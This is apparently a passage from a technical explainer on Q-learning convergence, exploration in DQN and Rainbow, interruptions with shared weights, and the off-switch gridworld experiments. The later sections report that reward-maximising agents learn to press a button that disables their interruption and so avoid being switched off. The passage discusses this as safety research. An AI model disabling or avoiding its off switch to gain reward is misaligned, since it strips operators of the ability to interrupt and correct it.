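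If the agent always acts at random, the second solution disappears and Q-learning converges to Q* from any start. This is the opposite of Baird's example, where less exploration solved the problem. A designer who does not know the process therefore cannot tell from these results which ε to use. Mehta and Meyn suggest running the algorithm several times and keeping the policy that performs best.

With a single weight, the agent provably converges to one of finitely many solutions under Meyn's type of policy. With two weights, it might also cycle forever. No efficient algorithm is likely to solve the problem in general, because Liu and colleagues cite a proof that finding an optimal policy is NP-hard even when Q* is linear in the given features.

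### How deep agents keep exploring

The deep Q-network, or DQN, learned to play Atari video games from screen images and made deep Q-learning famous in 2015. It explored with an epsilon-greedy rule in which ε fell linearly from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames of training and then stayed at 0.1. With the 18 actions of the full Atari controller, each action therefore always had at least about a 0.6% chance of being chosen. DQN used a discount factor of 0.99, for which Meyn's limit on ε is about 0.0001, though that limit applies only to linear approximation.

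DQN also trained on random samples of its stored past steps, and it computed its targets from a copy of the network that it refreshed only occasionally. Both changes make training steadier in practice, but neither guarantees convergence. In the two-state example with equal visits to all pairs, w would still grow by 8% each time the agent fitted it fully to the targets and then refreshed the copy.

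Not all later agents keep a fixed minimum exploration rate. Rainbow, a 2017 extension of DQN, originally explored by adding random noise to the network's weights. The network learns the strength of the noise, so it can reduce its own exploration. But epsilon-greedy is still common. Nanda and Chen (2025) list epsilon-greedy, softmax and mixtures of the two as the usual choices in practice, and Liu and colleagues report that practitioners usually prefer epsilon-greedy.

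As in the corridor, giving every action a minimum probability does not ensure that a deep agent reaches the states that matter. Practitioners hope that the network generalises well enough from the states the agent does see, but none of the convergence results for tabular Q-learning address this generalisation.

### Interruptions and shared weights

Interruptions change how often an agent visits each state-action pair. This does not affect the values that a single Q-learner with a table converges to, but it can affect them when the estimates share weights. El Mhamdi and colleagues conjecture that a neural network may overfit to the states into which interruptions push the agent, fitting them closely at the expense of others. They suggest training more often on stored steps from periods when nobody had interrupted the agents for a long time. They expect this to solve the problem but do not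 test it.

The two-state example supports this concern. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, an uninterrupted agent learns the correct values. If an operator forces the agent back on a random third of its steps, the share of steps on which it goes falls from 95% to about 63%, below the two thirds needed to keep w from growing. The values then diverge, although the agent still visits every state-action pair at a steady rate and records the actions it actually takes.

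#### The off-switch experiment

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) tested deep agents in a small simulated warehouse. The agent has to reach a goal through a narrow corridor that contains an interruption tile. When it steps on the tile, it has a 50% chance of being held there until the episode ends. It can take a detour to a button that disables the interruption. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

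*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the environment for a language-model agent, reports that the direct route takes 8 steps and the detour takes 12. The direct route earns 42 points if nothing stops the agent, and the detour earns 38. An interrupted agent loses 100 points, so the direct route is worth −29 on average. An agent that maximises its reward will therefore press the button. Leike and colleagues instead want the agent to ignore the risk of interruption, so their hidden performance score counts only uninterrupted episodes, in which the direct route earns more.

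"AI Safety Gridworlds" tested Rainbow and A2C, an on-policy agent that adjusts its policy directly. With some tuning, both learned to optimise the visible reward quite well across the test suite, but neither performed well on the hidden scores in the group of environments that includes the off switch.

Rainbow is off-policy, but its result does not contradict Orseau and Armstrong's theorem that Q-learning is safely interruptible. The theorem covers only interruptions that replace the agent's action, and here the agent stays on the tile whatever action it chooses. Even tabular Q-learning would therefore converge to values that favour the button.

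In the later off-switch test by Langlois and Everitt, where Q-learning left the switch alone, interruptions did replace the agent's action. Langlois and Everitt also added an open cell below the interruption tile so that an interruption would not depend on the agent's history, and they numbered the states instead of showing the agent a picture of the grid. The two experiments therefore differ in more than the kind of interruption, but the theory predicts the difference in behaviour from the kind of interruption alone.

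*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) also uses the off-switch environment. It applies the same indifference criterion for safe behaviour, under which the agent should neither disable the switch nor avoid it to gain reward.
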